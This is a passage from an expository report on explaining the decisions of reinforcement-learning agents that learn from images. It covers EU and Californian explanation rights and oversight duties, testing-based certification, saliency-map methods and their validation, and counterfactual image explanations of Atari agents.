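These GDPR duties rarely apply to robots. A delivery robot that films a pedestrian collects personal data, so the company has to inform people about the filming. But steering around the pedestrian is hardly a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. If the robot injures someone, the effects are serious, but the injured person would still have to persuade a court that a steering command was a decision about them under Article 22. That would extend the article beyond its typical cases, which are refusals of credit or a job.

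An agent that reads job applications from screenshots and rejects some of them without human involvement falls much more clearly under Article 22. Adding a human at the end may not change that. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that a credit score was itself an automated decision where a lender drew strongly on it. The employer would then have to explain which of the applicant's data mattered. An explanation that named individual pixels would be useless to the applicant, so the employer would need to change the application itself, for instance by adding a year of experience, and check whether the decision changed.

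The EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, adds another right to an explanation. Under Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, a person can demand an explanation from the deployer (the organisation using the system) if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers high-risk systems listed in the act's Annex III, which includes uses such as education and employment. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

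Article 86 requires the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. An employer might comply by explaining that software ranked the applications, a manager rejected the bottom half, and experience counted most. This could help an applicant without revealing anything about how the network works internally. The right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, interprets this to mean that the GDPR takes precedence.

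Article 86 excludes one entry in Annex III, safety components in critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists road traffic, digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Of the areas Annex III covers, these are some of the most likely to use an agent that controls something physical. If a system that learned from camera images manages traffic lights and delays an ambulance, the patient has no right under Article 86 to learn why.

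The date the right in Article 86 takes effect is not entirely clear. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the AI Act this July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. However, FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, and Article 86 has no separate date.

But under the amended Article 111, in the official text on EUR-Lex, if a high-risk system reaches the market before the postponed rules begin, the act applies to its operators only if the design later changes significantly. For the systems in Annex III, the rules begin on 2 December 2027. An employer using a system from 2026 could therefore argue that Article 86 does not yet bind it, and might never do so if the design stays the same. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities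 must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. The GDPR right does not depend on any of these dates.

California has a comparable rule. From 1 January 2027, under regulations its privacy agency adopted in 2025, businesses that use automated technology to make a significant decision about a consumer must explain, on request, the technology's logic and how it affected the outcome. The regulations cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care, and apply only when the technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. They could apply to an agent that reads screenshots and rejects tenants, but a robot's choice of path does not count as a significant decision.

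### Making a product safe and overseeable

Most of the AI Act's transparency duties require the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, to inform the deployer. Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks. If the system can provide information that helps explain its output, the instructions must also describe that capability.

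The phrase "where applicable" allows a high-risk system to have no explanation feature. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* links explanation techniques to several parts of Article 13, but a provider can meet much of the article with good documentation. The instructions could note what never varied in training, such as the position of CoinRun's coin. This information is meant for deployers, not for the passenger or the cyclist. According to Recital 72, which gives the reasons for the duty, it should help deployers understand the system, evaluate it and fulfil their own obligations.

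Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the provider to enable the people who supervise the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its capacities and limits, notice anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The article gives the remote operator a much stronger position than the passenger, because the provider has to design the product so that the operator can supervise it.

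Checking whether a provider has succeeded is hard. An inspector can go through a checklist quickly, but finding out whether people catch the system's errors takes experiments in the setting where they work, as *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses. For example, a system with a stop button would pass a checklist item requiring one, even if the operator had only half a second to press it.

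Whether Articles 13 and 14 apply depends more on the purpose of a system than on how its developers trained it. The examples below all assume a network trained on images, and a system new enough to fall under the rules:

| What the agent does | Articles 13 and 14 | Explanation to the person under Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects job applicants | From 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Controls traffic lights as a safety component | From 2 December 2027 | No |
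| Steers an instrument in a medical device that needs outside assessment | From 2 August 2028 | No |
| Drives a car or flies an aircraft | Not directly | No |
| Moves an industrial robot arm | Not directly, but matching machinery rules are due by 2 August 2028 | No |
| Books a restaurant table in a browser | No | No |

The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives two conditions for AI in a regulated product to count as high-risk. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must need third-party assessment. The 2026 amendments define a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council say that software meant only for convenience or better performance does not fulfil a safety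 function. The maker of a traffic-light agent might therefore present it as a way to shorten queues, but the maker would still have to show that a failure would not endanger anyone.

Medical devices remain under the AI Act's own rules, according to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*. If a hospital used an agent trained on images to steer an instrument, the provider would have to give the hospital the information required by Article 13. The patient could ask the hospital about the treatment under medical law but would have no claim under Article 86, because it covers only systems in Annex III.

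The AI Act leaves the details for some products, including cars and aircraft, to sector laws. When the European Commission adopts new aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take the act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. For fully automated vehicles, a 2022 EU regulation on type approval already requires manufacturers to show approval authorities, but not passengers, through documents, audits and tests that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk.

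The 2026 amendments moved machinery into the same group. The text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to add health and safety requirements for AI to the machinery rules. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements on transparency and oversight, and must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, nobody can know exactly what a factory will receive with a robot arm that learned from camera images.

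For systems that stay under the act's own rules, the amendments also let manufacturers keep selling a model already on the market when the rules begin, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For a device controlled by a neural network, it matters whether retraining counts as such a change, because the provider could replace all of the network's weights, and with them the agent's behaviour, without changing the hardware.

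Regulators can demand explanations that users cannot. The EU's AI Office supervises many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which could include agents that operate a browser. Under the amended AI Act, it can order the company to provide access to such a system and related explanations, and can impose daily penalties if the company obstructs an inspection. The amendments also list types of AI for which an outside assessor must show competence, including systems that process images and video and systems that learn from their environment. An assessor of a robot that learned from camera images by trial and error would plausibly need competence in both.

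### Would certification serve people better?

Airline passengers rely on an authority that tested the aircraft and on rules for the people who fly and maintain it, without asking why the autopilot changed course. The same approach could protect people from an image-trained agent better than any explanation. A cyclist benefits from a car that has passed a demanding test even if nobody explains its decisions, and an explanation after a collision comes too late to protect the cyclist. Tests also measure how often the agent causes harm, which is what people ultimately care about, while an explanation can be convincing even when it is wrong.

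Testing has a cost that can be calculated. If an agent fails with probability $p$ on each journey, independently of the others, the probability of $n$ journeys without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, a tester needs enough faultless journeys to bring this probability down to 0.05, so

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}.$$

Showing that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 journeys without a failure. This is expensive on a road but easy in a simulator, and the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the network.

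Certifying an agent from test journeys works only if those journeys resemble the real ones. The CoinRun agents could have passed 30,000 levels with the coin at the far right and still have run past it once someone moved it. A certificate would therefore have to state the conditions it covers, and someone would have to decide which conditions to vary. An explanation can help with that decision by suggesting what the agent may be relying on.

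Defenders of testing can answer that ideas for tests do not have to come from explanations. Langosco and colleagues and Blüml and colleagues both found failures by altering the games, and neither group needed an explanation of a particular decision to know that a change was worth trying. For an agent that controls a machine, this is a strong argument for funding varied tests before explanations for passengers.

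The argument is much weaker for decisions about individuals. Certification might reduce the number of wrong decisions, but suppose tests show that an agent still wrongly rejects 1% of qualified job applicants. A rejected applicant can't learn from this result whether she is one of them or whether the employer misread her qualifications, and it doesn't include a reason for her rejection that she could dispute. This is why BEUC wants explanations under Article 86 to let people challenge decisions, an aim the Court of Justice also adopted in Dun & Bradstreet.

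The operator's case lies between these two. Test results can show where an agent tends to fail, but an operator has to recognise such a situation as it develops and decide whether to intervene. If there is no time to read an explanation before deciding, it is better to have the car stop by itself or to keep it off the routes where it fails. If there is more time, an explanation may help. In a small study by Wu and colleagues, participants working alongside agents performed better when they had one.

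Developers often need both explanations and tests of the agent's behavior. One practitioner in the interviews worked on a self-driving car that kept colliding with other cars in roundabouts. The collisions did not reveal the cause, but the explanations suggested that the agent mistook a roundabout for an intersection and could not find the traffic lights. The team added a separate module for roundabouts, but only further driving could show whether it had fixed the problem.

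## Showing which parts of the image mattered

The most common way to explain the actions of an agent that learns from images is a saliency map, a heat map whose bright regions mark the pixels that most strongly influence the agent's output. Researchers often refer to these regions figuratively as the agent's "focus" or "attention", but the map does not show why those pixels influence the output.

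### Blurring one patch at a time

One way to find out whether a region matters is to hide it and see how the network responds. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, chose a pixel, blurred the current frame around it, ran the network again and measured how much the output changed. They repeated this across the frame and drew the results as colour over the image. The blurred frame is

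$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A \odot M$$

where $I$ is the original frame, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The mask $M$ is close to 1 at the chosen pixel and falls smoothly towards 0 around it, so the rest of the frame stays sharp. A grey square would hide the region more completely, but it would also add edges and colours to which the network might react.

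The patch's score is half the squared change in the network's raw action scores:

$$S_{\pi} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a (z_a - z'_a)^2$$

Here $z_a$ is the score of action $a$ for the original frame and $z'_a$ is its score for the blurred one. The agents had learned with A3C, so their networks also estimated the return, $V$. The researchers made a second map for this estimate with $S_V = \tfrac{1}{2}(V - V')^2$. They blurred the 80-by-80-pixel frames around every fifth pixel in each direction, which gives 256 patches per map.

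Suppose an agent scores its three actions 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5. Blurring one patch changes the scores to 1.2, 1.1 and 0.5, so the patch gets ½(0.64 + 0.01) = 0.325. Blurring another patch raises all three scores by 1, which gives ½(1 + 1 + 1) = 1.5. The second patch looks almost five times as important, yet it has no effect on what the agent does. The agent converts scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

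$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

which depends only on the differences between scores. Blurring the first patch lowers the probability of the top action from 0.63 to 0.42. Blurring the second leaves every probability where it was.

When rewards are sparse, the same flaw can almost entirely hide the reason for a choice. When the door is 100 steps away, the key-and-door agent's best action has a Q-value of 0.366 and waiting has 0.362. If blurring a patch swapped these two values, the agent would stand still, but the patch would score only 0.000016. If blurring another patch lowered all six Q-values by 0.1, the agent would act as before, but that patch would score 0.03, nearly 1,900 times as much. The map would show what the agent's estimate of success depends on, but not which patch decides its next step.

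### Isolating the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, replaced the squared change with a score that concerns only the action the agent chose. They called the method SARFA, for Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution. Its specificity term, $\Delta p$, is the drop in the chosen action's softmax probability when the patch changes. The relevance term leaves out the chosen action, recalculates the probabilities of the others before and after the change, and compares the two sets using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$, which is 0 if they are identical and grows as they move apart. The two terms combine as

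$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}.$$

$S$ is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. Applied to the example, with a third patch added, this gives:

| Action scores after blurring | Half the squared change | $\Delta p$ | $K$ | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 1.1, 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.212 | 0.999 | 0.350 |
| 3.0, 2.0, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2.0, 1.8, 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.139 | 0.942 | 0.242 |

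The patch that raised every score now gets 0. The new patch in the last row affects only an alternative action, and SARFA ranks it below the first patch even though their squared changes are nearly equal. Specificity accounts for most of this difference, because $K$ falls to one half only when the divergence reaches 1. For the key-and-door agent, the patch that lowers all six Q-values gets 0. The patch that makes the agent stop is now the brighter of the two, although its score is only about 0.001.

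The relevance term can lower the score of a region that explains the agent's choice. Suppose the key-and-door agent waits for the skull to pass. Blurring the skull raises the value of walking on and barely changes the value of waiting, so the term lowers the skull's score. But a user who asks why the agent isn't moving would want to see the skull highlighted.

Puri and colleagues tested their maps on forty chess players of intermediate strength, who solved puzzles with or without a map of the pieces behind the correct move. Players solved 56.67% of the puzzles without a map and 72.41% with a SARFA map. A poor map can be worse than none, since players solved only 40.84% with maps made by the formula of Greydanus and colleagues, and 24.60% with maps based only on the change in the chosen move's Q-value. The paper's text, however, describes the Q-value maps as slightly better than none. The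 study shows that SARFA maps helped people find good moves, but not that the maps match the program's calculations. For Atari, the paper offers only example images.

### What blurring misses

Puri and colleagues acknowledge that removing information from an image cannot show that something absent matters. If the key-and-door agent has learned to go left whenever the key icon is missing, its decision depends on an empty area at the top of the screen. Blurring that area leaves it empty, so the map stays dark over the only region that matters.

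Testing patches separately also fails when two regions carry the same information. Once the character has the key, for example, the icon is present and the ledge is bare. If the network can use either cue, blurring one changes little because the other remains, and the map may highlight neither.

Earlier frames cause a similar problem. The key-and-door agent receives four frames at once, so an engineer has to blur the same patch in all four. Greydanus and colleagues blurred only the latest frame, but their recurrent agents remembered earlier ones. In Pong, they found that as the ball approached, the agent's own paddle mattered and the ball hardly did. They concluded that the agent had memorised a series of moves that worked against a predictable opponent. However, the agent might instead have tracked the ball in its memory, and blurring the ball in one frame would then make little difference.

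To study the agent's memory, Greydanus and colleagues shrank its recurrent state by 1% and measured how much the policy changed. In Pong and Breakout (a game where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks), the effect was largest just before the ball reached the paddle. They called this result preliminary because the policy might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. Even if the result holds, it shows only when memory matters, not what the agent remembers.

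### Other ways to make a map

A gradient map shows how steeply the output $f$ changes with the brightness of each pixel, $\partial f / \partial x_i$. A single backward pass through the network computes the slopes for all pixels. But the slopes describe changes to the image that might never occur in the game, such as faint speckles, and Greydanus and colleagues found the maps hard to interpret.

Users who think in terms of objects may prefer a map that does the same. In *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Li, Sycara and Iyer painted over one object at a time with the background colour and measured

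$$w = Q(s,a) - Q(s_o,a)$$

where $s_o$ is the screen without the object. A positive $w$ means that the object raises the expected return, as a key should, and a negative one means that it lowers it, as a skull should. Squaring the change would lose this sign. The cost is one extra run of the network per object, but the program must be able to recognise the objects first, and it will miss anything not on its list.

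*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) suggests turning object maps into sentences such as "I chose to go right to avoid the ghost". The map could show that the ghost affected the value of going right, but the claim that the agent's purpose was to avoid the ghost would need a separate test.

Relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels:

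$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}} R_j$$

$R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, and $q_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to it. If a unit with relevance 2 receives contributions of 3 and 1 from two units below, those units get relevances of 1.5 and 0.5, which still add up to 2. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, preferred this method because its maps are usually sharper than gradient maps and it avoids running the network hundreds of times. The method requires access to the network's weights, which someone outside the company may not have. Saulières also describes a selective version that follows only the most relevant neurons and gives more compact maps.

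Designers can also build the map into the agent. An attention layer assigns each location in the image a weight that controls how much information from that location reaches later layers. These weights affect which action the agent chooses, unlike a map reconstructed afterwards. But they show only how much information passed through, and later layers may not use it. The layer also has to be added before training, so this method doesn't help explain an agent already in use.

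### Catching an agent that cheats

A saliency map is especially valuable when it reveals something that nobody could notice by watching the agent play. Greydanus and colleagues deliberately created such a case by training agents to imitate an expert agent in three Atari games. They added "hint pixels" at the top of every frame, which encoded the expert's most probable action for one group of agents and had random values for a control group. After three million frames, all the agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by their behaviour. The saliency maps clearly distinguished the groups in all three games, because the agents given real hints relied on the hint pixels.

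The researchers then showed 31 students videos of one cheating and one control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Video only | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Cheating agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Before seeing the maps, 67.7% of the students thought the cheating agent mainly used the ball. Afterwards, the same share identified the hint pixels. This is encouraging evidence that people without training can read a map, but the improvement in the table amounts to seven students, and eight still preferred the cheating agent. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look may also have helped.

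*A Differentiable Atari VCS* (2026) points out that the hint pixels were the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues could verify a map, because they had added the crucial feature themselves. For an ordinary trained network, nobody knows what the correct map is. The hint pixels were also an easy test because they were small, separate from the game and enough to determine the action.

Maps can still suggest where to look for a fault. Greydanus and colleagues examined agents that played Ms. Pac-Man badly and found that several did not track the ghosts, which kill the player. So they checked the rewards and noticed that being caught gave a reward of 0 instead of a penalty. They suggested that the reward was too sparse for the agent to learn that ghosts were dangerous. Anyone could confirm the missing penalty from the game's rules, but showing that it caused the poor play would have required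 training another agent with a penalty.

### Checking the maps against the network

Matching human expectations doesn't prove that a map is faithful, so Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared maps with the networks themselves in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They trained deep Q-networks on Breakout, Space Invaders, Frostbite and Ms. Pac-Man and took 1,000 screens from each game. Besides SARFA and the blurring method, they tested occlusion sensitivity, which slides a black square over the image; RISE, which averages the results of many random masks; and LIME, which hides groups of pixels and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

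They first replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that reflects what the network learned should then change a lot. The blurring method's maps changed little when the output layer, which produces the action scores, was randomized. Using black patches instead of blurred ones hardly helped, but counting only the change in the chosen action's score largely fixed the problem. This supports Puri and colleagues' objection to adding up the changes in all the scores.

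In a second test, they hid the whole screen and uncovered 84 pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. With a good map, the network's output for the original action should recover quickly, giving a large area under the curve. They measured this separately for the Q-value and for the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the state's overall value. No method did well on every measure. SARFA was generally best at finding what affected the advantage when the hidden screen was black, while occlusion and RISE were better suited to the value of the state. For example, SARFA left the displayed game score dark in every map the researchers looked at, while the other methods regularly highlighted it, because the score is more useful for judging how well the game is going than for choosing the next action.

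What the researchers used to hide the pixels mattered just as much. These are the average areas for the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man:

| Map | Hidden screen is black | Hidden screen is random noise |
|---|---|---|
| SARFA with black patches | 1.70 | −0.74 |
| SARFA with blurred patches | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Random map | 0.06 | −0.22 |

SARFA with black patches clearly beat a random map in one version of the test but did worse than one in the other. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, a random map had the highest average of all the maps in the main comparison when noise was used to hide the screen, though results varied widely between screens. Each map therefore shows how sensitive the network is to a particular kind of change. Anyone presenting a map should state which output it concerns and what replaced the hidden pixels, because a different choice could highlight other regions.

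The time needed to compute these maps limits who can use them. Huber and colleagues chose settings that took at most about three seconds per map. The finest blurring took over 20 seconds on their graphics card, which is acceptable for an auditor but usually too slow for a remote operator. Huber and colleagues also cite work suggesting that a saliency map alone may not be suitable as a final explanation for end users, and some researchers have combined maps with video summaries of the agent's behaviour.

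### Testing the stories people attach to maps

Even a faithful heat map shows only bright regions, which someone still has to interpret. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined how researchers interpret them. From a set of 90 papers, they collected 46 claims that 11 of the papers made about Atari agents based on saliency maps. Every claim treated the bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three came with an additional experiment.

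In two of the three experiments, researchers modified the game. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it, and the agent passed by without eating it. In Space Invaders, an agent had learned to shoot from the left. When they inverted the formation of enemy ships, it kept shooting from the left without success. In the third experiment, they ran more games of Seaquest and confirmed that the agent, which steers a submarine, mostly died from lack of oxygen.

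Some of the other claims would be hard to test. One is that an agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and another is that a racing agent "celebrates in advance" when it is about to reach its target. An experiment could provide evidence against such claims only if someone first specified what behaviour would count as misunderstanding or celebrating.

Atrey and colleagues therefore proposed a fixed form for these claims:

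$$\{\text{concepts } X\} \text{ are salient} \implies \text{agent has learned } \{\text{representation } R\} \text{ resulting in } \{\text{behaviour } B\}$$

For the key-and-door agent, someone might claim that the key is salient because the agent has learned to locate it and walk towards it. An engineer could test this by moving the key to the right of the room. If the claim is true, the bright region should follow the key and the agent should walk right. The engineer must change the game itself, so that the network receives a screen the game could produce. Blurring produces screens that never occur in play, and the network was not trained to give sensible outputs for them.

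The researchers tested three popular kinds of claim about agents playing versions of Breakout and Amidar that let the researchers control every object. The agents were trained with A2C, a policy-based method closely related to A3C. The researchers repeated the tests with gradient, blurring and object maps.

In Breakout, players can score quickly by digging a tunnel through the wall and sending the ball above it. The tunnel was bright on the maps, and Atrey and colleagues tested whether this meant the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. They shifted the bricks sideways, which moved the tunnel without changing its shape. The tunnel became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the paddle and ball to the far left, but the original pattern did not return. The tunnel's brightness depended on its position, so the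 maps were not good evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general. It might still have learned to exploit a tunnel in one particular place.

In the maze game Amidar, the maps often showed the displayed score as brightly as the player's character. One possible reason was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers tested this by resetting the score to 0 every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, keeping it fixed, and counting down from 3,000. All four changes affected the agent's rewards, often because it died early, but the score's brightness stayed close to its original pattern. Across the three kinds of map, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness never exceeded 0.29. The maps correctly showed that the displayed score affected the network, but they gave almost no indication of which changes would harm the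 agent.

Experiments did not support the last claim, that enemies in Amidar become brighter on the maps as they approach because the agent has learned to watch for nearby danger. On maps made by blurring, closer enemies tended to be slightly brighter during normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, only one of the five still showed a statistically significant relationship, and it was weak. Object maps showed no significant relationship for any enemy after the move, and gradient maps did not respond at all.

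Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps can suggest hypotheses but cannot establish explanations without further evidence. Their experiments covered two games and one type of agent, so they do not show how often explanations based on these maps are wrong. Huber and colleagues object that people had to inspect maps both to form the hypotheses and to check them. This objection weakens the case for using the procedure as an objective measure of a map, but the practical warning still holds. An end user who sees a key highlighted on a map usually can't move the key and run the agent again, so the person presenting the map has to do that test first.

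### Using maps to predict failures

Beylier and colleagues accept much of this criticism and try to make maps reliable enough for experiments. They add up the relevance of all the pixels in each object, which gives one number per object instead of a picture open to interpretation. They then track these numbers through training, compare groups of agents, repeat the main results with other kinds of map, and check whether differences in the numbers correspond to differences in behaviour.

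In Breakout, the researchers trained ten agents with each of four learning methods. By the end of training, deep Q-networks and a variant that predicts a range of returns placed about 60% of their relevance on the bricks, while agents trained with A2C and PPO placed about 20% there. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the deep Q-networks and their variant lost nearly all their score at some stages of training, a weakness that was visible in the maps but not in their normal scores. The A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the displayed score and the wall above the bricks, which none of the agents relied on much, had no measurable effect.

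Their second experiment tested whether maps could show the effects of a reward. They built versions of Pong with two balls and ran 100 trials in which each agent could reach either ball but not both. In one version, hitting the second ball brought no reward. The agents' maps still gave that ball some relevance, which suggested they would sometimes chase it. They did, though they mostly went for the rewarded ball. In another version, hitting the second ball earned a reward. Those agents preferred the second ball, and their maps gave it the higher relevance. Swapping the balls' colours did not change these preferences.

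They also trained a simulated arm to press the button that matched a colour on a screen. When the buttons stayed in place, the network relied heavily on the arm's sense of its own position and little on the image of the buttons. Agents trained with moving buttons gave the buttons significantly more relevance, although they performed much worse because the task was harder. The case with fixed buttons resembles the key-and-door agent that always finds its key on the left. Low relevance for the key could alert a developer that the agent has learned the key's location instead of learning to recognise the key.

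Saulières describes a study in which agents' relevance maps grew closer to human visual attention as the agents learned, and Beylier and colleagues add that this trend went along with better performance. The agents may still have used the information differently from people, since two players can depend on the same ball for different reasons.

The test with recoloured bricks is stronger evidence than a convincing picture because the researchers compared groups of agents and included a change that should have been harmless. But the method needs someone to label the objects in advance, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that this can obscure relationships such as distance and speed. If the skull had high relevance for the key-and-door agent, a user would not know from this whether the agent jumps because the skull is close, is moving towards the character, or has reached a certain spot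 on the floor.

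## Showing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation shows a changed case, which a saliency map does not. For example, when the key-and-door agent waits for the skull to pass, the explanation can show an edited version of the screen where the agent would keep walking, which helps a user see what the agent responds to. It can also keep the screen the same and show what would have happened if the agent had kept walking, which helps a user see what the agent achieves by waiting.

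Atrey and colleagues tested claims about saliency maps by choosing a change and watching what the agent did. Image editing is similar, except that someone chooses the action and a program searches for a change to the image that would lead the agent to take it. The search is hard because almost all changes to thousands of pixels produce noise instead of a game screen. Saulières found only five methods that explain decisions with changed states, and three of them use generative models, which are networks that produce new images resembling their training images.

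### Redrawing the frame

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, built the first such method for Atari agents. Their agents had learned with A3C and output a probability for each action. The method works in four steps:

1. An encoder network compresses the frame to 16 numbers. During training, another network learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction as uncertain as possible. The 16 numbers therefore keep mainly what has little bearing on the action.
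2. A generator network learns to redraw the frame from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. It needs both, because the encoder has removed the information about the action.
3. To make an explanation, the program changes the probabilities to favour another action, $a'$.
4. The generator redraws the frame using the original 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

In step 3, simply setting the probability of $a'$ to 1 can give poor images, because the agent may never output anything like it. The program instead takes the 256 numbers in the agent's last hidden layer, $A(s)$, and uses a further network, $E_w$, to compress them to a point of 128 numbers. It then moves this point to find

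$$z_w^* = \arg\min_{z_w} \left\{ \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\bigr) \right\}$$

where $D_w$ expands the point back to 256 numbers and $\pi$ gives the resulting probability of $a'$. The squared distance keeps the edit small, while the logarithm falls as $a'$ becomes more probable. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.9 lowers the logarithm from −0.11 to −2.30, which is worth a squared distance of up to about 2.2.

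Thirty people who had just played Space Invaders rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real frames averaged 4.97, edited frames 4.00, and frames from a stripped-down version of the method 1.93.

In another study, 60 people had to identify which of two Space Invaders agents was faulty. The faulty agent had learned with its own ship masked out of its input, but both agents scored about the same. Participants watched a video of each agent and then saw ten explanations per agent, each with the original frame, a changed frame and highlights over the differences. Half the participants saw edited frames, and the other half saw real frames from 25 million steps of play, which the researchers had matched to the originals using the agent's internal numbers.

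| Changed frames | Found the faulty agent from video | Found it after the explanations | Named the fault after the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by the generator | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| Closest real frames | 63% | 47% | 17% |

The real frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, which confused people. The edits never moved the faulty agent's ship, which was the clue participants needed. Both groups looked at the agents a second time, so a second look cannot explain the improvement. However, the researchers had tuned the generator separately for the faulty agent to make its edits easier to see.

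### Translating between actions

An edited frame should make the agent choose the other action. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GANterfactual-RL* for Olson and colleagues' method, using the same two Space Invaders agents. The edits produced the intended action only 18% of the time for the normal agent and 17% for the faulty one. If the pictures in the user study were no better, most of their labels, such as "on this screen the agent would move right", were wrong. Participants still found the fault, and the ship that never moved was a true clue to it.

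Huber and colleagues treated the problem as image translation, like turning horses into zebras without changing the field behind them. They sorted an agent's screens by the action it took on each and trained a generator $G$ to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. A second network, the discriminator, learned to distinguish real screens from generated ones and to guess the agent's action. The generator had to produce screens that passed as real and that the discriminator assigned to the intended action. To keep the edits small, the researchers also penalised

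$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert s - G(G(s,a'),a) \rVert_1,$$

the average difference between the original screen $s$ and the result of translating it to action $a'$ and back to the original action $a$. A generator that moved a ladder for no reason would have trouble putting it back in the right place.

Across five agents, these edits produced the intended action 46% to 70% of the time, compared with 17% to 28% for the older method. For one agent, the rate fell from 59% to 45% when the researchers did not remove duplicate screens from the training data and balance the number of screens per action.

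Many edits still failed, probably in part because the generator learned from the discriminator's predictions about the agent rather than from the agent itself. The test was also artificial because it fed the agent four copies of the edited frame, so nothing on the screen appeared to move. Users can run each edit through the agent and discard the failures, which is fast because generating a frame takes about a hundredth of a second.

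In a user study, participants saw five screens from each of three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards and picked the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. Out of 3 points, they averaged 0.8 without explanations, 1.18 with the older method's edits and 1.65 with the new ones. After exclusions, these groups had 30, 28 and 23 people. People who never looked at the explanations they were given were excluded, but the group without explanations could not be screened this way, so the groups may have differed in diligence. The edits did not help people choose the better agent for scoring points or surviving, and people were no more satisfied with them than with plain screens. Some complained of visual artefacts.

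### Taking away the key

Suppose the key-and-door agent's character has the key and is moving right, towards the door. A user wants to know whether the agent heads for the door because of the key. An engineer could erase the key icon from all four frames, but the ledge is already bare, so the edited screen would contain no key at all. The game never produces such a screen. A consistent edit erases the icon and puts the key back on the ledge. The engineer tries every combination and gets these invented results:

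| Key icon | Key on the ledge | Possible in the game | Agent's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shown | No | Yes | Right |
| Erased | Yes | Yes | Left |
| Erased | No | No | Left |
| Shown | Yes | No | Right |

The consistent edit supports the claim that the agent needs the key before it heads for the door. The two impossible screens suggest that the network relies on the icon and not the ledge, but this evidence is weaker because the network never trained on such screens. If the agent had gone right in all four cases, the key would not explain its choice.

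A single action doesn't show where the agent is heading, since the route back to the ledge might begin with a step to the right. The engineer should therefore also set the game's memory to "no key" and let the agent keep playing.

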